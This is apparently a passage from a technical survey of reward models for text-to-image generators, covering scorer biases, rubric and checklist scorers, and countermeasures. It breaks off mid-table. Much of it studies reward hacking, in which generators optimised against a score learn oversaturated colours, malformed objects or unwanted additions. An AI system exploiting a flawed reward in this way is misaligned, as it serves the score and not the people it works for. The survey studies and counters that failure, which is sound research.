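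Hiring can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues disqualified candidates whose trial annotations differed too much from the majority's, leaving 198 of 210. Such tests, which Xu and colleagues also used, exclude people who click at random, but also careful people with unusual taste. Wu and colleagues let candidates explain their disagreement, which separates the two groups better but takes more work. Their 57 contractors were still a narrow sample, with 37 of them aged between 25 and 35.

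### The case for a single ordering

When a user wants one picture, even a system with ten separate criteria must choose one image, and training a generator requires deciding which images to make more likely. Giving up the single score therefore only changes where the trade-off is made. Every way of combining rankings has faults, but the Borda count at least uses each voter's whole ranking.

The average preference is also a reasonable target when nothing is known about the user. Wu and colleagues argue that many people's average preference reflects a general tendency, and that a model of it can predict choices better than a single person does. The personalisation study supports them. If chance is 50%, weights shared across users account for 19.5 of the 27.1 points that the personal model gains over guessing.

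The defence works best for choosing a single image for a stranger, and is weaker for training a generator that millions of people will use. If 60% of them prefer photographs and 40% prefer watercolours, the generator can maximise the score by making photographs every time the prompt leaves the style open, rather than 60% of the time. The 40% then always get their second choice in those cases. The score also works poorly for choosing several images to show together, because the two highest-scoring images will probably both be photographs, while one of each would give everybody the style they prefer.

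Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward model can't represent the variety of human aesthetics. They suggest training several different ones and limiting the use of each.

### A score that people can inspect

Most of these problems come from discarding information before or during training, which a system can avoid while still returning a single number. Suppose a system stores an image's scores of 0.9 for fit and 0.4 for beauty, shows that it weights them equally, and reports 0.65. A teacher who needs a diagram can look at the two scores, raise the weight of fit to 0.8 and get 0.80. The system still returns one number for each image, and a generator can still be trained on it. Bai and colleagues' personal score is also a single number, but users can see the 50 weights and 50 dimension scores behind it, even if some of the dimensions are hard to name.

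With ImageReward or PickScore, the teacher cannot adjust the trade-off between fit and beauty. It is spread over millions of network weights, and nobody chose it explicitly except in the annotation guide. ImageReward's annotators had already rated fit and fidelity separately. Keeping an anonymous ID for each annotator would have taken almost no effort and would let researchers study differences in taste later.

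Showing a separate score for each criterion helps only as far as the criteria are clear. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of generated graphic designs, two groups of five professional designers judged typography differently. One group looked at the choice of font, spacing and alignment, while the other checked whether the design contained the words the prompt asked for, correctly spelled. A poster with beautiful lettering and a misspelled headline would do well with the first group and badly with the second, and a single typography score would not show the spelling mistake.

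## Which image features raise the score, and can a generator exploit them?

ImageReward and PickScore output a single score for an image, without separate ratings for colour, detail or spelling. Researchers can find out what changes that score by editing an image and scoring it again, mapping which parts of the image affect the score, or examining the numbers inside the network.

### Edits, maps and probes

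In a controlled edit, a researcher changes one feature of an image, such as its saturation, and leaves everything else alone. Both versions have the same prompt, so the prompt offset cancels and any change in the score comes from the edit. That doesn't yet show a bias, because people may like the more saturated version too. The researcher therefore also needs votes between the two versions. If y is the original, y′ is the edited image and a share p of people prefer y′, then

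excess = r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose extra saturation raises an image's score by 0.8, which predicts that 69% of people will prefer the edited image. If 69% do, the excess is zero. If people split evenly, the excess is 0.8, and a generator can raise its score by that much without producing images that people prefer overall. This calculation assumes that the score is calibrated. If it isn't, the clearest evidence of bias is that the score rises even though most people prefer the original.

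Edits work well for testing features that a formula can change, such as brightness, contrast and saturation. Style and detail are harder to isolate, because turning a photograph of a cat into a watercolour also changes the fur, the edges and perhaps the cat's expression. The size of the edit also matters, since a score may rise with 10% more saturation and fall with 50%.

An attribution map marks the parts of an image that affect the score most. One method covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score drops. Another calculates how the score responds to a small change in each pixel. The map might highlight the area above the horned cat's head, but it wouldn't show whether the score depends on the horns, their sharp edges or the bright sky behind them. It would also hardly show the effect of overall brightness, which is spread across every pixel.

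A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a feature, such as the presence of horns, can be read from the network's internal numbers. If it succeeds, the network has the information, but the score may not use it. We can check this with PickScore's formula. If adding horns changes the image's list of numbers by a small step d, the score changes by about T × (E_txt · d), ignoring the rescaling of the list to length 1. That change can be near zero even if the probe is always right. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a more complex classifier might still find it.

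### Brightness, composition and colour

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, measured biases less directly, through their effects on a generator. They studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of an image. The generator made 16 candidates for each masked image, and a scorer picked the best and the worst. Yuan and colleagues then trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimization. They did this with several scorers and had GPT-4 rate the brightness, composition and colour of the results:

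| Generator | Scorer that chose the pairs | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

Training on HPSv2's choices made both generators' images brighter, busier and more vivid than training on PickScore's did. The gap in colour is 10.6 points for BrushNet but only 1.2 for FLUX.1 Fill. The training may have changed FLUX.1 Fill less, since HPSv2's choices raised its average HPSv2 score by 0.13 points, compared with 0.31 for BrushNet.

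Yuan and colleagues conclude that HPSv2 tends to score bright, detailed, vivid images higher and that PickScore tends to score them lower. The ratings support the claim that the two scorers differ, but there are no ratings for the untrained generators, so PickScore could just as well be neutral.

In their analysis of the training data, GPT-4 rated 1,000 pairs from each scorer's dataset. In HPSv2's data, it rated the winning images higher than the losing ones by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. Such small differences would better explain a score that doesn't respond to colour than one that rises when colours are muted.

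The gaps in HPSv2's data don't prove that its annotators cared about vivid colours either. If the better generators also made more vivid images, colour would predict the winner even if annotators chose by sharpness. A reward model could then learn colour as a shortcut, a feature that correlates with winning in the training data but doesn't cause it.

PickScore can lead to muted images, but when Ma and colleagues used it to select images over several rounds, the results were oversaturated. Inpainting may limit saturation because the new area has to match the rest of the picture, whereas repeated selection can make the whole image more saturated each round. Kirstain and colleagues themselves note that PickScore sometimes favours a beautiful image over a more faithful one.

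Nudity and other explicit content appear to be another shortcut. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that generators fine-tuned with PickScore made more explicit images than those fine-tuned with HPSv2, even for harmless prompts. It attributes this to the many explicit prompts in Pick-a-Pic. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because both images in a pair have the same prompt. Users must also have tended to choose the more explicit image, and the network must have applied that preference to other prompts.

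### Do the scorers penalise detail?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give detailed, attractive images scores that are too low. They divide the information in an image into a part S that it shares with the prompt and an extra part E. If the prompt contains information P, they treat the CLIP score as roughly

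S / √(P × (S + E))

If the prompt contains 4 units of information and the image conveys all of them with no extra detail, the score is 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1. Adding 12 units of extra detail lowers it to 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5. A picture of a cat on a rooftop would lose points for details the prompt didn't mention, such as chimneys and clouds.

This is more of an analogy than a derivation, since CLIP compares two lists of numbers and doesn't measure information. But it makes a testable prediction. Ba and colleagues had a language model expand plain prompts with more detail, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo made images from both versions:

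| Scorer | Images from plain prompts | Images from expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

The averages for the three preference models fell only slightly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, ImageReward's drop of 0.041 corresponds to about a 51% chance that the plainer image is preferred, and PickScore's drop is smaller still. So the scorers barely penalised the added detail, but they didn't reward it. An expanded prompt can also make the generator neglect part of the original request, in which case a lower score is correct.

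A second test is evidence against a general penalty on detail. Ba and colleagues added a third image to pairs from Pick-a-Pic, using a newer generator and an expanded version of the prompt. PickScore scored this image above the pair's winner 75.4% of the time and above the loser 86.9% of the time.

Ba and colleagues trained their own scorer on these groups of three, always labelling the new image as the best. The scorer ranked the new image first in 100% of the test pairs that included it, which suggests that it learned to recognise the newer generator's images. On real votes between the two older images, its accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 74.8% for PickScore. Its almost 10-point advantage in average accuracy therefore comes entirely from pairs whose winner the researchers had fixed in advance.

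The user study is better evidence that the new scorer is useful. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred images from the generator trained with the new scorer to those from the original generator in 67.3% of comparisons, and to those from a generator trained with PickScore in 71.4%.

### Malformed objects

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scorers detect structural faults, such as a bent tennis racket or a duplicated arm. It uses 202 pairs of images, one faulty and one clean, for the same prompt. These pairs are closer to a controlled edit, but the two images can still differ in other ways. A scorer gets one point for ranking the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

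| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Vision-language model that checks the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |

With 202 pairs, the standard error of these accuracies is about 3.5 points, so HPSv2's 53% can't be distinguished from guessing. The object detector and the prompt checker gave both images in most pairs the same score, because a distorted object, such as a racket with a bent frame, is still recognisable.

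If a change makes colours more vivid and also bends rackets, HPSv2 will raise the score for the colours and barely lower it for the bending. A generator can therefore end up producing bent rackets even if the bending itself doesn't raise the score.

### What happens as training continues

The decline under RAFT was the clearest early warning. In human evaluations over three rounds, the generator's win rate against the original fell from about 50% to 21%. On deliberately difficult prompts, it fell from 42.3% to 33.0% and then to 26.2%.

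Besides overfitting, Xu and colleagues blame the training images. RAFT relies on an "expert" generator to keep the training from straying too far, but even an expert can fail on difficult prompts from real users. If all the images for a prompt are poor, the highest-scoring one is still poor. These win rates alone don't prove reward hacking, which also requires the ImageReward score to have risen. Repeated training on a generator's own output could also degrade its images even if the scorer had no flaws.

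In experiments by Ba and colleagues, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on PickScore raised its average PickScore from 22.03 to 22.72 and its aesthetics score from 6.56 to 6.92. But the share of objects with the right colour on the GenEval benchmark fell from 0.80 to 0.74, and from 0.55 to 0.48 for prompts that give different colours to different objects. It isn't clear whether people would prefer the original generator overall. Annotators compared two other trained generators with both the original and the PickScore version. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the comparisons with one of these generators imply that the PickScore version is better than the original, while the comparisons with the other imply that it's worse.

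Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro with HPSv2 as the reward. In the smaller version, which has one billion weights, HPSv2 and aesthetics scores rose, while measures of whether the images showed the right objects fell. Most of their runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but they plot only the first 1,200 for HPSv2 because its metrics collapsed soon afterwards. PickScore showed no consistent rise. In *Pref-GRPO*, however, PickScore rose while HPSv2 training made the generator worse, so PickScore doesn't reliably reveal the problem.

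GPT-4o judged the finished seven-billion version on another benchmark:

| Reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Prompt checker | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPSv2 and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

HPSv2 made the images prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful. With the same reward, however, the one-billion version's realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452, its consistency rose from 0.242 to 0.296, and its aesthetics also improved.

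Ban and colleagues found a similar contrast between two newer generators, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. They saved each generator at five points during training and reported the best result. FLUX.2 won 50.7% of comparisons with its original version when trained only on their own preference score, and 46.1% when trained on PickScore. In both cases, its win rate on faithfulness to the prompt fell below 50% and kept falling. Ideogram 4 ranked higher than FLUX.2 on Arena's leaderboard before this training, but won only 26.6% and 33.4% of comparisons with its original version, even with an extra reward for correct lettering.

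In both studies, optimizing for the score worked less well for the better generator. This is probably because a weak generator can raise its score by fixing obvious mistakes, while a strong one has fewer left to fix and must rely more on exploiting the scorer's errors. However, the two pairs of generators also differ in other ways, and the judges disagree. GPT-5.4 put FLUX.2 at 41.7% with the Arena score and 51.7% with PickScore, while Gemini ranked the two scores in the opposite order.

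### Countermeasures that keep a single score

The most common safeguard keeps the trained generator close to the original. ReFL does this by using ordinary captioned images for half of each batch of 128, and reinforcement learning usually does it with a penalty for drift. Such a penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, because it doesn't depend on whether people like the result.

Early stopping is even simpler, but someone has to decide when to stop, and they can't rely on the score to do it. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that stopping before the collapse leaves its causes in place. Ban and colleagues used both safeguards, with a small penalty for drift and a separate judge to choose the best of five checkpoints, but training on preference scores alone still brought almost no improvement.

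Researchers combine several scorers into an ensemble in the hope that their errors differ. Yuan and colleagues ranked the 16 candidates by each scorer and averaged the ranks, so the scorers' different scales didn't matter. An image ranked 1st by HPSv2 and 9th by PickScore averages 5, so it loses to one ranked 3rd and 4th, which averages 3.5.

| Scorer that chose the pairs | BrushNet, GPT-4 rating | FLUX.1 Fill, GPT-4 rating |
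|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 84.6 |

The ensemble did nearly as well as the best single scorer for each generator, so developers wouldn't have to know in advance which scorer suits their generator. But averaging can't remove an error that all the scorers share, and Yuan and colleagues later found that their ensemble still led to some reward hacking. In the test by Hong and colleagues, combining HPSv2 with the object detector raised all three of GPT-4o's ratings, but the images still had malformed objects.

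Another option is to add a scorer for the missing quality. Hong and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic faults and used the probability of "no" as the score. They used about 200 labelled images to improve the question's wording automatically. This scorer ranked the clean image higher in 80% of their pairs. Adding it to HPSv2 and the detector raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism from 0.570 to 0.647, but lowered its aesthetics from 0.676 to 0.588. They consider the drop in aesthetics a reasonable trade-off for less exaggerated colour.

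While training their scorer, Ban and colleagues randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation by at most 5%. They kept the label the same, so tiny differences in colour became less useful for predicting the winner. But larger differences survive these changes. A winner that is 20% more saturated than the loser remains more saturated even if its saturation falls by 5% and the loser's rises by 5%. Ban and colleagues didn't test the effect of this step separately.

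Their other safeguard targets faults that they had found in a trained generator. They examined 205 failures of FLUX.2 and saw two recurring problems: garbled text that nobody had requested, and a drift towards photographs when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. In the next run, a vision-language model checked for both faults. If z is an image's normalised preference score, and v is 1 when the check finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the new score is

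z′ = z − v × max(0, z)

If an image contains garbled text, a score of 1.5 drops to 0, but a score of −0.5 stays the same. A clean image gets no bonus. When Ban and colleagues instead gave a bonus for passing the check, the generator's win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6% with their own preference score, and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore. A bonus gives the generator a new target, and it might learn to avoid text altogether, since an image without text can't contain garbled text.

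The run without any check won 64.2%, so this safeguard didn't raise the overall win rate, but it did raise the share of wins due to clean text from 3% to 9%. All these runs also rewarded the generator for following the prompt.

### Is the single number to blame?

Ban and colleagues attribute the loss of faithfulness to the use of one overall score, in which a gain in beauty can make up for a missing object. For example, if the score is the sum of beauty and fit to the prompt, a change that raises beauty by 0.3 and lowers fit by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, so training will reinforce it.

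Even if a system rates fit and beauty separately, adding the ratings lets a generator make up for a missing object with beauty. A rule that gives no reward for beauty when an object is missing would prevent this while still returning a single number. The important choices are therefore which qualities to include and how to combine them.

Training on rewards that focus on the prompt can likewise degrade qualities the reward leaves out. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 with a reward that measured only whether images met a checklist of the prompt's requirements, the trained model won just 36.6% of comparisons with the original, and its images lost detail. Using the object detector as the reward also made the larger Janus-Pro's images less realistic.

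Splitting the score into parts wouldn't remove a shortcut in the data either. If vivid images usually win in the training pairs, a separate colour score trained on those pairs will also be higher for vivid images.

Separate labels can, however, help with faults that the scorer misses. HPSv2's failure on malformed objects might come from a weak image encoder, older training images, or labels that record only the overall winner. The MPS results suggest that the labels are the cause, because Zhang and colleagues' CLIP-based network judged detail much better when they trained it on separate detail labels. Its encoder evidently had much of the information already. Probing HPSv2's features could show whether they also contain information about bent rackets.

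The training method matters too. With ImageReward as the scorer, repeated RAFT made the generator worse but ReFL improved it, so a scalar score isn't enough by itself to cause the decline.

A fair test of the scalar claim would use one set of images with separate human ratings for fit to the prompt, beauty and realism. One reward model would learn to predict the sum of the ratings, and another with the same architecture would predict each rating and then add them up. If people's opinion of the generator's images fell sooner when it was trained on the first model, predicting a single number would be the cause. Neither Ban and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues ran this comparison.

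## Do separate criteria, rubrics or written reasons solve the problem?

Nobody seems to have run that comparison. But several teams have built reward models that judge an image part by part, or that reason in writing before they score it, and have tested them against ordinary scalar models. The results for MPS, which gives four scores, suggest that such models will be much more accurate on a single criterion such as detail but almost no better on overall preference.

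### A checklist with learned weights

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) broke the judgement of an image into 61 yes-or-no questions. Annotators answered them for 48,000 images from the ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 datasets, giving about 3 million answers. They agreed on 89% of the answers, compared with 65% to 78% agreement on overall preference in the older datasets. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the answers are more reliable, because if almost every image deserves a "yes" to some question, two people will usually agree on it even if one of them isn't paying attention.

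Xu and colleagues then trained CogVLM2, a vision-language model, to answer the questions itself. The score is a weighted sum of its answers:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁

Here xᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and wᵢ is that question's weight. The two horned-cat images show how this works, with questions and weights invented for the example:

| Question | Weight | Sharp cat without horns | Blurred cat with horns |
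|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt asks for? | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Is the image at least fairly sharp? | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Is the image very sharp? | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Is the animal's body free of distortion? | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| Are the colours pleasant? | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The two questions about sharpness stand for one graded judgement, which is also how VisionReward handles degrees of quality.

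Xu and colleagues fit the weights to 44,000 human choices between two images. For each pair, they subtract one image's answers from the other's, which gives −1, 1, 1, 1, 0 for the two cats. Logistic regression then finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with 61 adjustable numbers instead of millions. The cats' totals differ by 1.0, so the model predicts that 73% of people prefer the sharp one.

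The checklist helps with the prompt offset. CogVLM2 learned each answer from labels on single images, and an image with 61 "no" answers scores 0 whatever its prompt, so training can't freely add 3 to the score of every cat image. An offset can still arise if the model answers "yes" more readily for some subjects than for others.

The weights don't depend on the prompt, however, so fit to the prompt counts as much for a labelled diagram as for a phone wallpaper. Only one of the 61 questions is about this fit, while 25 are about fidelity. If the prompt describes a horned cat of a certain colour on a certain roof, an image that only leaves out the horns gets the same "no" as one that also gets the colour and the roof wrong.

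On the HPSv2 test set, VisionReward picks the preferred image 81.7% of the time, slightly less often than HPSv2 (83.3%) and MPS (83.5%). It comes first on 500 pairs that Xu and colleagues collected, with 59.5% against 57.6% for PickScore, excluding ties, a lead of at most ten pairs. So VisionReward predicts overall preference about as well as the scalar models of its time, and users can see how it reached each total.

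### Leaving out the trade-offs

Xu and colleagues also choose pairs for training a generator differently. They add up the weighted answers within each dimension, such as fit or fidelity, and keep a pair only if the preferred image scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. Ordinary direct preference optimization would use the two cats above, because the sharp cat has the higher total. Xu and colleagues would discard that pair, because the sharp cat loses on fit. If the sharp cat had horns, they would keep the pair and count it as the winner over the blurred one.

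The generator therefore never learns to give up horns for sharpness, or how much blur is acceptable to get horns.

This rule was tested on video. Choosing pairs by total score alone gave 5,270 pairs, and in 1,456 of them (28%) the winner was worse on at least one dimension. Training on all 5,270 pairs lowered the generator's average score for fit from 1.733 to 1.697, while training with the rule raised it to 1.766. The score for movement fell either way, from 0.053 to 0.034 without the rule and to 0.042 with it. The evidence is somewhat circular because VisionReward scores were used both to choose the pairs and to evaluate the results.

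Five human annotators also compared outputs from generators, including the image generator SDXL, trained with different reward models or preference datasets. They preferred the outputs from training with VisionReward. Its headline gain is for video, where the win rate was 31.6% higher than with its rival VideoScore. Neither result separates the effect of the rule from that of the checklist.

### The probability of "yes"

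A fairly sharp picture of a cat and a slightly sharper one may both get a plain "yes", which hides the difference between them. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the probability of "yes" can serve as a score, for example 0.62 for the first picture and 0.71 for the second. *RewardDance* (2025) uses the probability of a "yes" token as its reward.

Su and colleagues asked a two-billion-parameter vision-language model whether an image was a good image of its prompt, and trained the probability of "yes" on ImageReward's pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. This model stayed much better at matching captions to images than one trained with an ordinary score head, but its preference accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

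Their formula may explain part of that loss. It puts the difference between two probabilities into the logistic function, and that difference can't exceed 1, so the model can never predict a preference stronger than σ(1), or 73%. Even when it gives the winner a probability of 1 and the loser 0, the gradient with respect to the difference still has a magnitude of 0.27, so pairs it already ranks correctly dilute the training signal from the ones it gets wrong. Using the log-odds of "yes" would remove the limit, but Su and colleagues didn't try that.

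### Rules that a model writes

VisionReward's makers wrote their own questions. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, have a language model write the rules and let human choices decide which ones to keep:

1. They pick 256 pairs with varied prompts and, according to an existing reward model, clear winners.
2. Gemini 3 Flash gets the prompt, both images and the human choice. It explains the choice and turns its explanation into general rules.
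3. A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks each image against each rule. The probability of "yes" is the image's score for that rule.
4. Logistic regression gives each rule a weight, and the 20 rules with the largest positive weights survive.
5. Gemini looks at 16 pairs that the surviving rules get wrong, works out what they miss, and proposes new rules.

The last three steps run for ten rounds, and Kao and colleagues keep the version that does best on separate validation pairs.

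If dᵢ is the weighted lead of the preferred image in pair i, the regression minimises

Σ log(1 + e^(−dᵢ)) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is a penalty on every weight. If a rule about fingers adds almost nothing to a rule about hands, the penalty outweighs its small benefit and the finger rule's weight drops to exactly zero. Kao and colleagues also found that negative weights were a problem, because an image could lose points for satisfying a rule. Ruling out negative weights raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

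The paper reports that the method needs less than 0.01% of the annotated preference data. Its 256 pairs are about 0.017% of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs, which is still tiny. But the method also relies on two large pretrained models and on the reward model that chose the pairs.

Here are the results when the rules come from HPSv3's data. The figures for Qwen without rules count ties as half right:

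| Scorer | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Pick-a-Pic test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one image at a time, no rules | 58.0% | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, both images together, no rules | 59.4% | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one image at a time, with rules | 62.5% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| HPSv3 | 59.4% | 67.3% | 74.0% |

The paper compares the 62.5% with an accuracy of 26.5% for Qwen without rules, but that figure counts every tie as a mistake. The fairer gain from the rules is 4.5 points. The rules beat HPSv3 on the benchmark whose images resemble neither system's training data, and lose to it by ten points on HPSv3's own test. (The paper's figures for PickScore and HPSv2 on the two older tests look swapped, since it credits HPSv2 with the 70.5% that PickScore is known for on Pick-a-Pic. On Multimodal RewardBench 2 the two get 57.4% and 54.6%, so the rules win either way.)

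Kao and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with group-relative reinforcement learning. With short prompts, training on the HPSv3 score lowered the result on UniGenBench++, a later version of UniGenBench, from 61.0 to 58.8, while training on the rules raised it to 62.7. On TIIF, another test of prompt-following, both raised the result, from 65.3 to 68.8 with HPSv3 and to 71.6 with the rules.

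Thirty people also judged the generators. For each of 20 prompts, they picked the best of four images: one from the original generator, one from a generator trained on a scalar score, one from a generator trained on rules without learned weights, and one from the full method. They picked the full method 44.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. This is better evidence than the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that people preferred the full method to the scalar version, because the paper doesn't report how the other 55.2% of choices were divided. Twenty prompts is also a small sample, even with 30 annotators.

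### Ratings with a spread

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) goes back to ratings. Annotators rate each image from 1 to 5, in half points, on fit to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Their guide shows 15 to 20 example images for every whole-number score on each criterion. Annotators then compare images for the same prompt that they rated at the same level, and raise or lower an image by half a point if they can see a difference. This keeps the meaning of an absolute rating and adds some of the precision of a comparison.

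The guide is too long for a reward model to process each time. Its example images alone would take about 307,000 tokens, the units of a model's input. So Jin and colleagues train a large model, the teacher, to learn the guide's standards, and then train a smaller model, the student, to copy the teacher's judgements.

The teacher has 27 billion parameters. For one image and one criterion, it writes out its reasoning and then gives a probability to each possible rating. The score is the average rating weighted by probability, as in the ratings model for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. Two cat images can therefore score 3.8 and 4.2 even if 4 is the most likely rating for both.

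Training rewards the teacher for predicting a rating close to the human one, and for matching the gap between the human ratings of two images for the same prompt. If annotators gave two cat images 4.5 and 3.5, a predicted gap of 0.8 earns 0.95 out of 1, and a gap of 2 earns 0.75. A Bradley-Terry loss would favour the larger gap. The teacher's loss also directly raises the probability of the rating the annotator chose.

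The spread of these probabilities is the model's own uncertainty, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't measure how much people disagree, because most training images have only one final rating, which doesn't show whether ten people would have split between 2 and 5. Their test images have several ratings each, but they drop the highest and lowest before combining the rest, which removes some of the disagreement a distribution could have represented.

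The student has nine billion weights and learns to predict the teacher's final distribution from the prompt, the image and the criterion, without generating written reasoning. Its score also has a usable gradient, so a generator can be trained by following that gradient, as in ReFL.

On Jin and colleagues' own test set, the teacher matches human preferences 89.6% of the time and the student 88.6%. The teacher did better than the same kind of model trained either on scores, as in *RewardDance*, or with plain group-relative reinforcement learning. The test set is private, so these figures are of little use for comparing Z-Reward with HPSv3.

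Jin and colleagues report a net human preference of 41.3% for the trained generator over a version without reward training. If "net" means wins minus losses and there were no ties, people chose the trained generator about 71% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the comparison doesn't include a generator trained with a scalar reward, so it doesn't show that the distributions caused the improvement.

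### Counting horns, and writing about them

Su and colleagues use "visual reasoning" in their paper's title to mean recognising how many objects an image contains, where they are, and what colour each one is, rather than writing out reasons. Their tests of correct against incorrect captions cover all three. PickScore was right on 50.6% of one set of questions about positions, which is no better than guessing.

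They argue that training on preferences weakens abilities the network already had. HPSv3 averages 76.5% on their tests, against 89.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they describe as its base model. But Ma and colleagues name an earlier version, Qwen2-VL, as the base, so part of the difference may not come from preference training. A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Training on ImageReward's pairs lowered a smaller Qwen model's score from 85.4% to 78.4%, and lowered the score of a model from another family from 76.1% to 69.4%.

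To address this, they add about 37,000 training pairs that share an image and differ in the prompt. If two captions are paired with the same picture of a cat, the picture's sharpness and colours can't explain why one caption is right, so the model has to check the content. The prompt offset does not cancel when the prompts differ, so these pairs also help to make scores comparable across prompts.

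With these pairs, the smaller Qwen model reached 85.3% on the caption tests and stayed at 66.3% on ImageReward's test of human choices. Its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% on pairs of generated images that people had labelled for fit to the prompt. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with this reward model brought the generator's GenEval score to 61.5%, while training it with a reward model that used only ordinary pairs lowered the score from about 46% to 39%. No people judged these generators. Both reward models output a single number, so at least this part of the problem came from the training pairs and not from the use of a single score.

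Written reasoning did less well in Su and colleagues' tests. UnifiedReward-Think, which writes a long analysis first, scored 53.6% on ImageReward's test and 69.6% on the caption tests. The comparison is unfair because the model was trained only to compare two images, and they used it to rate single images. UnifiedReward, which was trained to rate single images, scored 60.0% and 77.2%. It gives whole-number ratings, so it can't express small differences.

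Su and colleagues therefore prefer models that give each image a continuous score. Such models need no reference image, run faster than models that write before scoring, and can tell apart two images that would both get a 4 on a whole-number scale. These are good practical reasons, but they don't show that the scores are more accurate than a pairwise judge's. Su and colleagues evaluated every model on single images, the setting that suits their own.

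### A preference score with checklists

Ban and colleagues keep the scalar preference score and add two checklists. One covers the requested content. Gemini breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and a vision-language model answers them for each image. This checklist's score is the share of "yes" answers.

Some questions depend on others. One prompt asks for a colouring-book page with a symmetrical mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, which Gemini divides into 16 questions. An image without skulls fails three of them (whether there are skulls, whether they are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala), so it scores 13/16, or 0.81. An image without a mandala fails eight and scores 0.50, while one with the wrong page orientation fails only one question for that error. These weights depend on how finely Gemini happened to divide each part of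 the prompt, not on anyone's choice, and no human annotators checked the questions.

The other checklist looks for unwanted additions. It became necessary because a generator can satisfy the content checklist by adding things the user didn't want. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the trained generator put a solid wooden horse on the table, which is easier to recognise but contradicts the prompt.

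Some additions are acceptable, such as flowers or a passer-by when the prompt asks for a country road in an Impressionist style. Ban and colleagues so had Gemini label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applied the second checklist only to the strict ones, about 31% of the training prompts. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, they agreed with Gemini 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

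The total reward is the sum of the three parts, each with a weight of 1. Before adding them, Ban and colleagues subtract each part's batch average and divide by its batch standard deviation. Using the whole batch avoids magnifying tiny differences within one prompt, but it doesn't remove the prompt offset. Suppose preference scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the prompt offsets have a standard deviation of 3. The combined standard deviation is 3.16, so dividing by it shrinks the standard deviation within a prompt to 0.32. If content scores vary equally within and between prompts, their standard deviation within a prompt becomes 0.71. Content would then count more than twice as much as preference when comparing images for the same prompt, even though both weights are 1. The offset also weakens the check for garbled text, which cancels only positive preference scores.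 If a low offset puts all of a prompt's images below the batch average, the check doesn't lower a garbled image's reward.

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 with different parts of the reward and had two models compare the results with the original generator. The first two columns of figures use Arena's preference score, the last two PickScore:

| Reward | Arena score, judged by Gemini | Arena score, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
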